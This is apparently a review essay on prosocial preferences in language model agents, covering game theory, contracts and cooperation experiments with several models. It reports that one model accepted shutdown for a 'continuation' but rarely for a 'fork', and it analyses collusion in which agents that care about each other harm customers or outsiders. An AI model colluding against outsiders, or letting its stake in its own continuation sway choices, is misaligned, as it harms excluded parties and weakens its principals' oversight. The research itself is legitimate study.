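# Prosocial tendencies in language model agents and their effect on multi-agent coordination

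## Prosocial tendencies, cooperation and coordination: the basic concepts

A language model agent is a language model that takes actions over many steps, using tools, memory or messages to others. More and more of these agents work alongside agents that serve somebody else. Suppose one agent is rebuilding a shop's website while another processes a laboratory's data on the same server, and the disk is almost full. The website agent could delete its own old files so that the laboratory's job can finish, ignore the other agent and carry on, or delete the laboratory's files to make room for its own. If its instructions don't mention the other agent, much depends on the dispositions it acquired in training.

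The shop is the website agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The laboratory's agent is its peer, another agent in the same setting with no authority over it. Developers train language models to be helpful to principals, and some of that helpfulness may carry over to peers. It is not obvious that this makes groups of agents work better, because a helpful agent is easier to take advantage of, and two helpful agents may help each other at the expense of people outside the pair. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) consider it harder to get many agents, each with its own goals, to cooperate reliably in a shared world than to align each agent with its own user.

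### A weight on others' payoffs

A prosocial tendency is a disposition to give weight to others' outcomes as well as one's own. Game theorists write it as a change in what an agent maximises. If u_i is agent i's own payoff, its utility becomes

U_i = u_i + w × (sum of the others' payoffs)

An agent with w = 0 is selfish, while one with w = 1 values a unit of payoff to a peer as much as a unit to itself. When an agent works for a principal, "its own payoff" usually means how well the principal's task goes.

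The literature has several versions of this formula, which can be converted into one another. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) adds a fraction α of total welfare to each player's payoff. Welfare here is the sum of all players' payoffs, so the agent's own payoff is counted twice, and w = α/(1+α). Huang and colleagues use the same form. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) instead splits a fixed weight between the agent and its partner. If the partner's share is θ, then w = θ/(1−θ), and a share above one half gives the partner's payoff more weight than the agent's own.

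Researchers cannot read w directly from a language model, so they infer it from behaviour. Abels and colleagues have a model play games, assume that it tends to pick actions with higher utility, and ask which weights make the observed choices likely. If a candidate set of weights gives a contribution of four tokens a probability of 0.3, and the model does contribute four, that choice multiplies the candidate's likelihood by 0.3. Their method also allows for short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last move and random lapses, since mistakes would otherwise be counted as kindness or greed. The estimates depend heavily on the setting. Without special instructions, three models gave a partner about as much weight as themselves in one-off allocation questions, but almost none in the games. A value of w therefore describes a model in a particular situation, and applying it to another situation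 requires further evidence.

### Four games

Most of the evidence on cooperation comes from a few simple games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In each pair of payoffs, the row agent's payoff comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives an agent more whatever the other does (5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if it defects), yet two defectors get 1 each where two cooperators would get 3. A situation is a social dilemma when, as here, each agent does better by defecting but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. Now give the row agent w = 1. Facing a cooperator, it values cooperation at 3 + 3 = 6 and defection at 5 + 0 = 5, so it no longer has a reason to defect. Facing a defector, it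 values cooperation at 0 + 5 = 5 and defection at 1 + 1 = 2, so it still cooperates and gets 0 itself. The weight that removes the temptation to defect therefore also makes exploitation possible, meaning that another agent can gain from this agent's cooperation without returning it.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. The three-player payoffs in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) can be described as a game in which each player has one unit and either keeps it or contributes it to a pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.5 and divides it equally among all three players.

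| Your payoff if | no one else contributes | one other contributes | both others contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **you contribute** | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **you keep your unit** | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

An agent always gets 0.5 more by keeping its unit than by contributing it, but each agent ends with 1 if everyone keeps and 1.5 if everyone contributes. Retaliation is also harder to target than in a two-player game, because an agent that stops contributing to punish a free-rider also punishes the other contributor.

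In a shared-resource game, what players take in one round affects how much is left for later rounds, and taking too much can destroy the resource. In the version that Abels and colleagues use, the stock regrows after each round up to a ceiling, but collapses permanently if the players leave too little. For example, a fishery might start with 20 fish, regain 6 a round up to a maximum of 20, and die out if a harvest leaves 5 or fewer. Two agents fish there for five rounds, and each chooses to take the same amount every round, either 3 or 8 fish.

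| | Other takes 3 | Other takes 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Take 3** | 15, 15 | 6, 16 |
| **Take 8** | 16, 6 | 8, 8 |

If both agents take 3, the stock recovers fully each time. One greedy agent exhausts it in the second round, and two exhaust it in the first. Over five rounds this is a prisoner's dilemma. Over ten rounds it is not, because with a restrained partner, restraint earns 30 while greed still earns 16, so a perfectly selfish agent that looks far enough ahead will hold back. Good conduct in such a game may therefore show foresight without any concern for others. Abels and colleagues make a similar point about their results, in which agents that placed almost no weight on the partner could still leave it with substantial earnings, because over-harvesting also cut their own returns.

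A coordination game with two equally good conventions presents a different difficulty. For example, the two agents on the server might have to save a shared file in the same format, where either format would work.

| | Other uses format A | Other uses format B |
|---|---|---|
| **Use A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Use B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

No agent in this game is tempted to act selfishly. With w included, a match is worth 1 + w and a mismatch 0, so format A looks as good as format B however large w is. A message, a custom or some feature that makes one option stand out can break the tie, but goodwill can't. Apt and Schäfer measure how large α must be before the best joint outcome is also an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The answer is 1 for their prisoner's dilemma. It is 0 for the "battle of the sexes", in which two people want to meet but prefer different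 places, because every way of meeting is already an equilibrium.

Cooperation is acting for mutual benefit where an agent could gain by not doing so. Coordination is fitting actions together so that they do not clash or duplicate each other, whether or not interests conflict. Agents can fail to coordinate without being selfish, as an experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows. The researchers fine-tuned one GPT-3.5 model on American driving rules, which have drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull to the left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the failure arose because each model followed a sound rule that was incompatible with the other's.

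### What can pass for prosociality

An agent that gives something up for a peer may do so for reasons that have little to do with the peer's outcome. The reason matters because it predicts what the agent will do next. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) consider an agent that cooperates with a copy of itself. When the two agents' rewards are opposed, the agent should keep cooperating if it gives weight to the group itself, but stop if it cooperates only because copies share its goals.

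Obedience is easily mistaken for a prosocial disposition, because experimenters often make agents prosocial by instructing them to be. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) reports that Huang and colleagues used a system prompt telling agents to maximise group welfare. When Abels and colleagues changed the persona from one that called for no altruism to one that called for complete altruism, the partner's estimated share of the weight in the games rose from 0.05 to 0.93. Prompting is a reasonable and convenient way to set w when studying how prosocial agents affect a group, but the resulting behaviour is a poor guide to how the same model will behave under a different prompt.

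Sycophancy is a tendency to flatter and affirm the user, even when the user is wrong. It is aimed at approval, which is not always beneficial. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophantic systems make their users less inclined to act for the benefit of others. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that agreement with correct claims and agreement with incorrect ones are represented in distinct parts of a model's internal representations, and that each can be strengthened or weakened separately. Its experiments did not test cooperation between agents, but they suggest that an agent's disposition cannot be inferred from its agreement alone.

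According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), sycophancy arises mainly in pre-training, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and in fine-tuning on example answers. The later stage that trains on people's preferences plays a secondary part. Cooperation might have a similar origin. A model that has absorbed many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma may answer "cooperate" because that is how such discussions tend to go. Of the behaviours that resemble a prosocial tendency, imitation is the hardest to separate cleanly from one. If a habit picked up from human writing survives a change of story and responds sensibly to a change in the stakes, it is a prosocial tendency under a definition that looks only at behaviour, whatever its source.

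Reciprocity for gain is easier to test. Tewolde and colleagues distinguish direct reciprocity, where an agent cooperates because the same partner can repay or punish it later, from indirect reciprocity, where it cooperates because future partners will see its record. A selfish agent has reason to cooperate in both cases, but not in a single anonymous round, where the recent models they tested defected. Perrault and Wilder vary this incentive by telling a model either that its counterpart will never learn of its choice or that later counterparts will see it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was more generous with credits when its choices were public, while publicity made little difference to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

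Perrault and Wilder also vary how they describe the partner, which shouldn't change any gain from cooperating. One description called the other model the agent's "continuation" and another called it a "fork", with the wording otherwise identical. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown so that a "continuation" could receive 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a "fork". Calculated gain can't easily explain that difference. But a disposition isn't very settled if changing one noun can alter it this much, and Perrault and Wilder warn that changes in framing can dramatically alter how current models behave.

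Another tendency is conformity, which means doing what the others do. A conformist looks generous among cooperators but acts selfishly among defectors, and it is an ideal partner in the game of the two file formats. Agents that run on the same model can resemble conformists without observing each other. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) cites a finding by Anthropic that such agents make correlated choices, so one poor decision tends to repeat across many of them. Similarly, two copies may both cooperate largely because they run the same computation.

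### Three ways for a group to fail

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of agents by whether the agents have the same objectives and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to fit their actions together. For example, two agents tidying a laboratory's disk may each delete a copy of a dataset because each assumes that the other is keeping one. Conflict, in the broad sense used by Hammond and colleagues, covers any outcome among agents with different but overlapping goals in which at least one agent could have done better without another doing worse. Wars and exhausted fisheries are examples. Collusion is unwanted cooperation. Economists usually use the term for secret deals, such as price fixing between firms, but Hammond and colleagues point out that intent may be hard to ascribe to simple AI systems and that existing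 law may not cover what they do. This report therefore uses the term for cooperation among agents that harms their principals or outsiders, or that the rules of the setting forbid. An outsider is anyone the group affects who does not belong to it, such as a customer.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating. If all the agents want the same thing, one can announce its plan and the rest can follow, because none has a reason to lie. However, conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because in those cases the agents' objectives themselves work against the outcome people want.

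They also respond differently to w, the weight an agent places on others' payoffs. Raising w does not help agents choose between two file formats, but it directly reduces the temptation behind conflict. It may make collusion worse, because two sellers that care about each other's profits have one more reason not to undercut each other. To the agents involved, dividing up a market can look much like dividing up a workload. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion in simulated markets, lists this "boundary problem" between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation as an open challenge.

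### From cooperative skill to cooperative disposition

The programme of building AI that cooperates took its name and shape from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The paper argued that AI research had focused too much on games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Most real situations mix common and conflicting interests. By the paper's rough count, 10–15% of the citations that machine learning papers made to multi-agent work went to games of pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers.

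Dafoe and colleagues also distinguished "vertical" coordination, between an agent and the principal it answers to, from "horizontal" coordination among parties whose preferences all count. They wanted cooperative AI to focus mainly on the horizontal kind. They took agents' basic preferences as given and asked what skills and institutions would let agents find joint gains by understanding one another, communicating and making credible commitments. Interest in the preferences themselves grew later. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) was an early attempt to measure how cooperatively GPT-3 and similar models act, and it noted that the desirable behaviour depends on the exact structure of the game. Hammond and colleagues list "cooperative dispositions" as one research direction among several. Huang and colleagues go furthest, arguing that developers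 must build agents to be prosocial because mechanisms, meaning rules of the setting such as contracts, reputation records or fines that change agents' incentives, cannot be enough. Yet they concede that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones unless there is a way to verify who is cooperative.

Helpfulness toward peers acts horizontally but may well come from vertical training, in which a model learns to serve the person giving it instructions. That training does not settle whose payoffs belong in the sum. Suppose the website agent has a w of 1 toward the laboratory's agent and 0 toward everyone else. It will agree to divide the disk between the two of them and lock out a student whose thesis is in the same queue. The deal looks much worse once the student's payoff is added to the sum. But if everybody gets the same weight as the shop, the shop may reasonably question whether the agent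 it pays for is working on its behalf. The evidence therefore needs to show whom an agent's helpfulness helps and who loses as a result.

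## Theory: when caring about others' payoffs helps a group

In most of the examples so far, an agent put a weight w of either 0 or 1 on its peer's payoff. Real agents may well fall somewhere in between. Simple algebra shows how much concern a situation requires, and that in some situations more concern has no effect or does harm.

### How much concern a dilemma needs

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent facing a cooperator values cooperation at 3 + 3w and defection at 5 + 0w, so cooperation is at least as good when w ≥ 2/3. An agent facing a defector values cooperation at 0 + 5w and defection at 1 + w, so cooperation is at least as good when w ≥ 1/4.

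| Weight w | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Stable outcome for two such agents | Sum of their payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/4 | defect | defect | both defect | 2 |
| between 1/4 and 2/3 | defect | cooperate | one defects, one cooperates | 5 |
| above 2/3 | cooperate | cooperate | both cooperate | 6 |

In the middle row, an agent with w = 1/2 defects against a cooperator but cooperates with a defector, so two such agents each want to do the opposite of the other. Moderate concern has turned their dilemma into a coordination problem about who gives way, and w does not determine which one does. Above w = 2/3 that problem disappears, but a defector can still exploit these agents because their w is also above 1/4.

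The order of the two thresholds depends on the payoffs. If T, R, P and S stand for the four payoffs from highest to lowest, an agent cooperates with a cooperator once w reaches (T − R)/(R − S), and with a defector once w reaches (P − S)/(T − P). If the payoffs are 8, 6, 3 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the thresholds become 1/3 and 3/5. An agent with w between them, such as 1/2, then cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. Concern for others therefore doesn't always invite exploitation, although one fixed w would stay in the safe range across many different situations only by luck.

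Apt and Schäfer give a general formula for the weight, α, that makes the best joint outcome stable. It is an agent's gain from deviating from that outcome divided by the whole group's loss. In the first game above, a defector gains 2 while the total falls from 6 to 5, so α is 2, which again corresponds to w = 2/3.

Increasing the group's size can raise or lower the w needed for cooperation. If cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises every other agent's by 2, two agents need a w of 1/2, while eleven need only 1/20 because each act of cooperation helps ten others. In the earlier public goods game, three players also need 1/2. With the same multiplier of 1.5, thirty players would need about 0.66, because a contributor gets back less of its own unit when more players share the pot. An estimate of w from two-player games is therefore not enough to predict whether a larger group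 of the same agents will cooperate.

Prosocial agents can raise a population's average payoff while leaving their own principals worse off. Suppose that in a large population a share q of agents always cooperate, the rest always defect, and agents are paired at random. Each agent earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Cooperators then earn 3q on average and defectors 1 + 4q. The population average is 1 + 3q − q², which rises from 1 to 3 as q goes from 0 to 1, so each additional cooperator helps the population as a whole. But cooperators always earn less than defectors, and when q is below 1/3 they also earn less than the 1 they would get if every agent defected.

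### Shared goals and risky ones

Concern for others could not break the tie between two equally good file formats, and it also has no effect on choices whenever n agents have exactly the same goal. If each agent receives the same payoff u and gives weight w to each other agent's payoff, its utility is u multiplied by 1 + w(n − 1), which leaves the ranking of its options unchanged. This holds even if one convention is better than the other. Suppose two agents get 2 each if both use format A, 1 each if both use format B, and nothing if they differ. An agent should pick A unless it thinks the chance that its peer will use B is above 2/3. This threshold does not depend on how much the agent cares about its peer, so two agents that both expect B will stay with B.

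Concern does help in the "stag hunt", where the better outcome is also the riskier one. Two hunters get 4 each if both go after a stag. Either can catch a hare alone and get 3, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. A selfish hunter should go after the stag only if it thinks there is at least a 3/4 probability that the other will too. If it also gives weight w to its partner's payoff, the required probability falls to 3/(4 + 4w), which is 3/8 when w = 1. It falls because a hunter who chooses a hare may leave its partner with nothing, and a prosocial hunter counts that loss. Both hunting hares is still stable, because an agent that is sure its partner will hunt a hare does best to hunt one too.

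Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, found this effect in agents that learn by trial and error. Making a single agent care about its partners' rewards raised the probability that the group settled on the good outcome, and could also raise that agent's own long-run payoff. They found the same in more complex settings, including some where the agents learned from raw images. A developer who controls only one agent in a stag hunt may therefore have a selfish reason to make it prosocial.

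### What a contract cannot see

A developer might prefer to change the payoffs rather than the agents' dispositions. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a fine of 3 for defecting makes two selfish agents cooperate, if someone can tell who defected. Huang and colleagues aim to show that such rules are often not enough. They build on the economics of incomplete contracts, which deals with agreements that can't cover everything that might happen.

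An example invented for this report shows the difficulty. Agent A can lend agent B some computing time. Lending lowers A's payoff by 4 and raises B's by 10 on good days and by 1 on bad days, which are equally common. Only A, which runs the scheduler, sees which kind of day it is. The best policy is to lend only on good days, for a net gain of 6 half the time, or 3 on average. A rule that cannot refer to the kind of day can average at most 1.5. Always lending achieves this average, since it gains 6 on good days and loses 3 on bad ones. Never lending gives 0, and lending at random falls in between.

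Now suppose A cares about B's payoff with weight w. Lending on a good day is then worth −4 + 10w to A, which is at least zero once w reaches 0.4. Lending on a bad day is worth −4 + w, which is negative until w reaches 4. If w is at least 0.4 and below 4, A therefore lends on every good day and no bad day, and the pair gets the full 3.

If B pays A a fee of 3 for each loan, A needs a weight of only 1/7 on B's payoff. If B pays exactly 4, the fee covers A's cost, so a selfish A is indifferent to lending. The slightest concern for B then makes A lend on good days only, a restriction the contract can't impose. A selfish A follows the same pattern only if the fee is exactly 4 and it breaks the tie in B's favour, since it never lends at 3.99 and always lends at 4.01.

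Huang and colleagues generalise the problem. In their model, the world can be in one of finitely many states, each with a known probability. A mechanism may fine, reward, restrict or advise the agents, but it cannot tell some states apart and must apply the same rule in those states. Their central assumption is that, for every available mechanism, there is at least one possible state in which no combination of actions that maximises the agents' total payoff is an equilibrium for selfish agents.

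Let γ be the smallest amount by which any inferior outcome falls short of the maximum, and p the probability of the least likely state. In a state where the mechanism fails, selfish agents fall short of the maximum by at least γ. They can at best match the maximum in all other states, so they never make up the loss. The expected loss is therefore at least p × γ, whatever the mechanism.

Almost all of the theorem's substance lies in its assumption that the mechanism fails somewhere, since a mechanism obviously loses something where it fails. Huang and colleagues describe two situations that guarantee such a failure in a strict social dilemma, where an agent always does better by defecting. In the first, some defection leaves the same evidence as good conduct, so the mechanism must pay the same in both cases and the temptation to defect is unchanged. In the second, the mechanism can detect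 the defection but cannot impose a fine or offer a bonus large enough to outweigh the temptation. Both situations seem common enough among software agents, which can do a careless job that passes every check. But the theorem doesn't apply where a mechanism can detect and punish the relevant act. It doesn't apply to the lending example either, because a fee of exactly 4 is just enough to make the best policy an equilibrium.

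Economists have argued about this for decades. In 1999 Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that a contract need not describe every event in advance, because parties who can forecast their possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate can do as well with a contract written in terms of payoffs. Huang and colleagues answer that other economists have disputed whether such commitments are realistic. In their abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference, they say that "no common mechanism" can eliminate the loss, which is weaker than saying that no mechanism can.

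Huang and colleagues also show that enough concern for others makes the best outcome an equilibrium. An agent's private gain from deviating is limited, so deviating stops being attractive if the agent puts enough weight on the welfare it would destroy. This requires the agents to have information that the mechanism lacks. If A couldn't tell good days from bad ones, no value of w would help it lend on the right days. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the best outcome is the only equilibrium, so agents may still settle on a worse one, as the hare hunters do. The paper further proves that concern never destabilises an efficient equilibrium that selfish agents already had, assuming that all the agents care to a similar degree.

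### Language models under contract

To test the theory, Huang and colleagues ran 27,000 one-shot games with five language models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. Each game was a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt presented as a business decision, such as whether two AI companies should enforce safeguards. The agents chose whether to cooperate or defect, and in half of the games they also chose high or low effort, which no contract could detect. They had no contract, an unenforced agreement in plain language, or an agreement that a coding model turned into an enforced program. Their prompts included an instruction to be selfish, an instruction to be prosocial, or neither.

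These results for the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort are the percentages of games that reached the best joint outcome, averaged over the five models.

| | Selfish prompt | Neither prompt | Prosocial prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| **Unenforced agreement** | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| **Enforced program** | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |

The results in the left column largely match the theory. Under enforced contracts, selfish agents cooperated in 82% of games but reached the best outcome in only about 40%, because they cut back on effort, which the contract couldn't enforce. In the games without hidden effort, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under enforced contracts shrank from about 60 percentage points to 16, a gap statistically indistinguishable from zero. The all-or-nothing score overstates the loss. In the stag hunt with hidden effort, selfish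 agents under enforced contracts reached the best outcome in 32% of games, yet they earned 87% of what prosocial agents earned without a contract. The corresponding figure for the prisoner's dilemma was 63%.

The middle column fits poorly with the conclusion that agents "must be built to be intrinsically prosocial". The large gap appears only when agents are told to be selfish. Agents given no instruction to be selfish or prosocial reached the best outcome in almost nine out of ten games once they had an agreement, even though nobody enforced it. Obedience may explain part of this success, since a sample prompt in the paper includes the instruction, "Honor your commitment and follow the agreed terms." Even so, a contract and whatever dispositions ordinary training had left were enough to reach the best outcome in most games.

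In the fishing game described below, the prosocial prompt redefines the reward. An agent that catches 10 fish while the others catch 40 is told "you get 50 as reward", so it is playing a different game, one in which everyone has the same goal. The near-perfect scores in the right column show that the models can work out the best joint action and will take it when told to, but they are not evidence of a prosocial disposition.

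Huang and colleagues also used the simpler games with no contract to estimate how much the models care without any such prompt. Converted to w, the estimates are 0.8 or more for GPT-4o, about 0.1 for GPT-5.4, and zero for the other three, though a slightly negative weight fitted GPT-5.4 mini's data best, as if it preferred its counterpart to do worse. Only GPT-4o exceeds the 2/3 needed in the prisoner's dilemma above. It is by far the oldest of the five and the only one that does not reason before answering. Yet the other four kept agreements well enough to reach the best outcome in 59% to 100% of the hidden-effort games in the middle column. Estimating w from games without promises evidently misses whatever leads these models to keep agreements.

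The fishing experiment ran for up to twelve months. Five agents shared a lake of 100 tons, and whatever they left at the end of a month doubled, up to the original 100. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake lasts and the group catches 600 tons. Averaged over the contract conditions, replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons and made the lake last four months longer. Unenforced agreements added about 30 tons. Enforced ones reduced the catch by about 28 tons, because the agents set their quotas far too low and renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which their contract was provably wasteful. A quota of 10 tons each would have worked well, so the problem was the agents' drafting, which could improve. In a second version, which is closer to the situation in the theorem, the lake's growth varied at random. Prosocial agents did nearly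 as well there, adding about 109 tons.

### Whose payoffs go into the sum

Welfare in the theorem is the total payoff to the agents in the game, so it excludes effects on anyone else. The fishing experiment has no such effects, but a market usually does.

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 10 per unit to supply. At price p, buyers purchase a total of 20 − p units from the cheaper seller, or half from each if the prices match. Selfish sellers undercut each other until the price reaches 10. The sellers then make no profit, and the buyers' surplus, the difference between what the product is worth to them and what they pay, is 10 × 10 / 2 = 50.

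If each seller instead gives the other's profit the same weight as its own and gives the customers no weight, both want the price that maximises (p − 10)(20 − p), which is 15. They sell 5 units for a joint profit of 25, the customers' surplus falls to 12.5, and the total falls from 50 to 37.5. If the sellers also give the customers full weight, they maximise the total and charge 10 again. Giving the customers half weight leads to a price of about 13.33.

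| Whom the sellers care about | Price | Sellers' profit | Customers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves only | 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Each other fully, customers not at all | 15 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Each other and customers fully | 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Here selfishness gives the best result, and concern for a peer does harm until it extends to everyone affected. An analyst who entered only the two sellers into Huang and colleagues' model would instead conclude that a price of 15 is the social optimum and that a law preventing it would cause a welfare loss. Their paper does not discuss such cases, though they acknowledge that maximising a total can be unfair and that they chose settings in which the highest total is also the best and fairest result for each agent.

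If each seller gives the other's profit a weight even slightly below 1, it still gains by undercutting. At a price of 15, a seller that charges a fraction less takes the whole profit of 25, while its rival loses 12.5. Apt and Schäfer prove the general result that no finite α makes the monopoly price stable when the sellers set prices once. Moderately prosocial sellers therefore don't threaten competition in this one-off market. Sellers that meet repeatedly can keep prices up in other ways, even when they are selfish.

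Narrow concern may also be more durable than broad concern. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2023) models a population whose members choose their own partners, and in which types that earn more become more common. Those who weigh both payoffs equally can lose out because they accept bad deals, and no fixed mixture of selfishness and concern for the total wins in every game. The types that persist care only about partners of their own type and maximise the joint payoff with them, and they do so even when nobody can observe types directly. The model concerns the evolution of preferences in general, but if firms keep the agents that earn them the most, a similar pressure could favour agents that cooperate with their own kind and ignore everyone else.

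### Groups in which only some agents care

The theorem also assumes that all the agents care equally, which is unlikely when different companies build them. Huang and colleagues warn that a single selfish agent can cause a collapse. In their lake, if four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 56, only 4 tons remain, too few for the fish to recover. The greedy agent's short-sightedness hurts it too, because it ends the game with 56 tons when restraint would have brought it 120 over the year.

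In other settings, altruistic agents themselves can make the group worse off. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, studies traffic in which some vehicles, perhaps self-driving cars, consider the delay they cause others when choosing a route, while the rest take the fastest one. Traffic flows as well as it can when every vehicle is altruistic, but it can flow worse when only some are than when none are.

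A made-up example shows how this happens. Fifty drivers from the east can use either a shared road or their own road, which always takes 19 minutes. Fifty drivers from the west can use either the same shared road or their own road, which always takes 10. The shared road takes a fifth of a minute for every car on it. When everyone is selfish, the eastern drivers use the shared road, which then takes 10 minutes, and the western drivers use their own, so all 100 drivers spend 10 minutes. If the eastern drivers are altruistic, each counts the 10 minutes they would spend on the shared road plus a combined 10 minutes of delay to the other cars, and takes the 19-minute road to spare them. Western drivers then move onto the shared road until it takes 10 minutes again. Nobody gains, and total travel time rises from 1,000 minutes to 1,450.

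Brown proves that in networks of this general kind, where delays grow in proportion to traffic, the increase can reach 50% but no more. This maximum occurs when exactly half of the traffic is altruistic, and the harm falls to zero as the altruistic share approaches 0% or 100%. The harm also depends on which drivers can use which roads. According to earlier work that Brown cites, altruists never make things worse when all drivers can choose among the same set of parallel roads. Similarly, *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) considers players who each pick one resource, where delay grows in proportion to use. Total delay is at most 33% above the minimum if no players are altruistic, and at most 20% above it if half are.

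Huang and colleagues know of a similar negative result but set it aside because congestion games have no action that is always cooperative. That limit on their claim is fair, but agents choosing between busy servers are in much the same position as the drivers. An agent that gives up its place in a queue helps only if no other agent immediately takes that place.

It also matters whether agents can see each other's concern for others. Wang and Wu report an earlier result by the economist Eddie Dekel and colleagues about populations whose members meet at random. Only efficient behaviour survives when all members can see each other's preferences, but selfish behaviour survives when none can. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect one another's code and admit only prosocial ones to the group. An agent could check another's prompt this way, but not a disposition acquired in training.

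*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) shows that visibility can also hurt cooperators. In its model, people send AI agents to play a prisoner's dilemma for them. Some people are selfish, and others are willing to cooperate if they expect the same in return. Without AI, the willing people can't recognise one another, so they all defect if there are too few of them. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an extra satisfaction worth 3 from mutual cooperation, this happens when they make up less than half of the population. Ao and Wu then offer everyone a "moral" AI that can only cooperate and that the other side can identify. Willing people can use it to show their intentions, which makes cooperation possible. But selfish people can identify it too, and they defect against it, getting 5 while its user gets 0. If higher earners become more common over time, the willing people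 dwindle, and eventually nobody uses the moral AI.

Making the AI harder to identify weakens this effect, and use of the moral AI then stops while more willing people are left. Small lapses in the AI's commitment, by contrast, make it more attractive to use, so the decline in willing people goes further. The most promising change is to let people refuse to deal with a partner after seeing which AI that partner uses. Both types may then adopt the moral AI and turn away anyone without it, which removes the selfish players' advantage. However, Ao and Wu find other equilibria in which selfish players do better, so the right to refuse a partner does not guarantee that cooperative agents last.

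## Experiments with small games: how cooperative language models are

The theory above takes an agent's concern for others as given. To see how language models behave when nobody sets that concern, researchers have them play small games like those described earlier. A program turns the payoff table into sentences, usually with neutral labels such as "Option J" in place of "cooperate", and asks the model to choose. In a repeated game, each new prompt also lists both players' earlier moves. The partner can be another model, a copy of the same model, a person or a fixed strategy such as tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then repeats the other player's last move. With a fixed strategy, researchers can work out the best reply and compare the model's choices with it.

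### Early models: generous but stubborn

Some early models cooperated far more than people do. People cooperate in about 37% of one-off prisoner's dilemmas on average, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 games in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025). Language models also did well in a repeated tournament against 240 classical strategies in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*. They were nice (they rarely defected first), provocable (they retaliated when a partner defected) and generous (they forgave).

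In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found that models were less forgiving and also weak at coordinating. They had five models, including GPT-4, play 1,224 games of ten rounds each against one another and themselves. A model's score was the points it won as a percentage of the most it could have won if both players had played in its favour. GPT-4 scored 87% in the prisoner's dilemma family of games, but 80% in the family that includes the battle of the sexes.

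In the prisoner's dilemma that Akata and colleagues used, players got 8 points each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected, while a lone defector got 10 and its partner nothing. GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with partners that never defected, including copies of itself. Once a partner defected, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Against a program that defected once and then cooperated nine times, it defected in all nine later rounds and scored 90 points, compared with 72 if it had forgiven. The researchers call this play selfish, although a purely selfish player would also have defected against the steady cooperators, at least in the last round. GPT-4 became more forgiving when they told it that the other player could make mistakes.

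In the battle of the sexes game run by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 got 10 points and its partner 7 if both chose one option, the reverse if both chose the other, and neither got anything if their choices differed. People often solve this game by taking turns. Paired with a program that alternated, GPT-4 kept choosing the option that could give it 10 points and averaged 5 points a round, when taking turns would have given it 8.5. When asked to predict its partner's moves, it did so correctly from the fifth round onwards, but it didn't act on the predictions. When the researchers had it predict first and then choose, it began to alternate in the fifth round, and the share of rounds in which the players' choices matched rose from 50% to 80%.

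The same step helped in games with 195 human participants. People who played the battle of the sexes with the predicting version matched its choice more often and scored about 0.7 points more per round. In the prisoner's dilemma, prediction slightly increased joint cooperation but did not clearly change people's scores.

### Does reasoning make models selfish?

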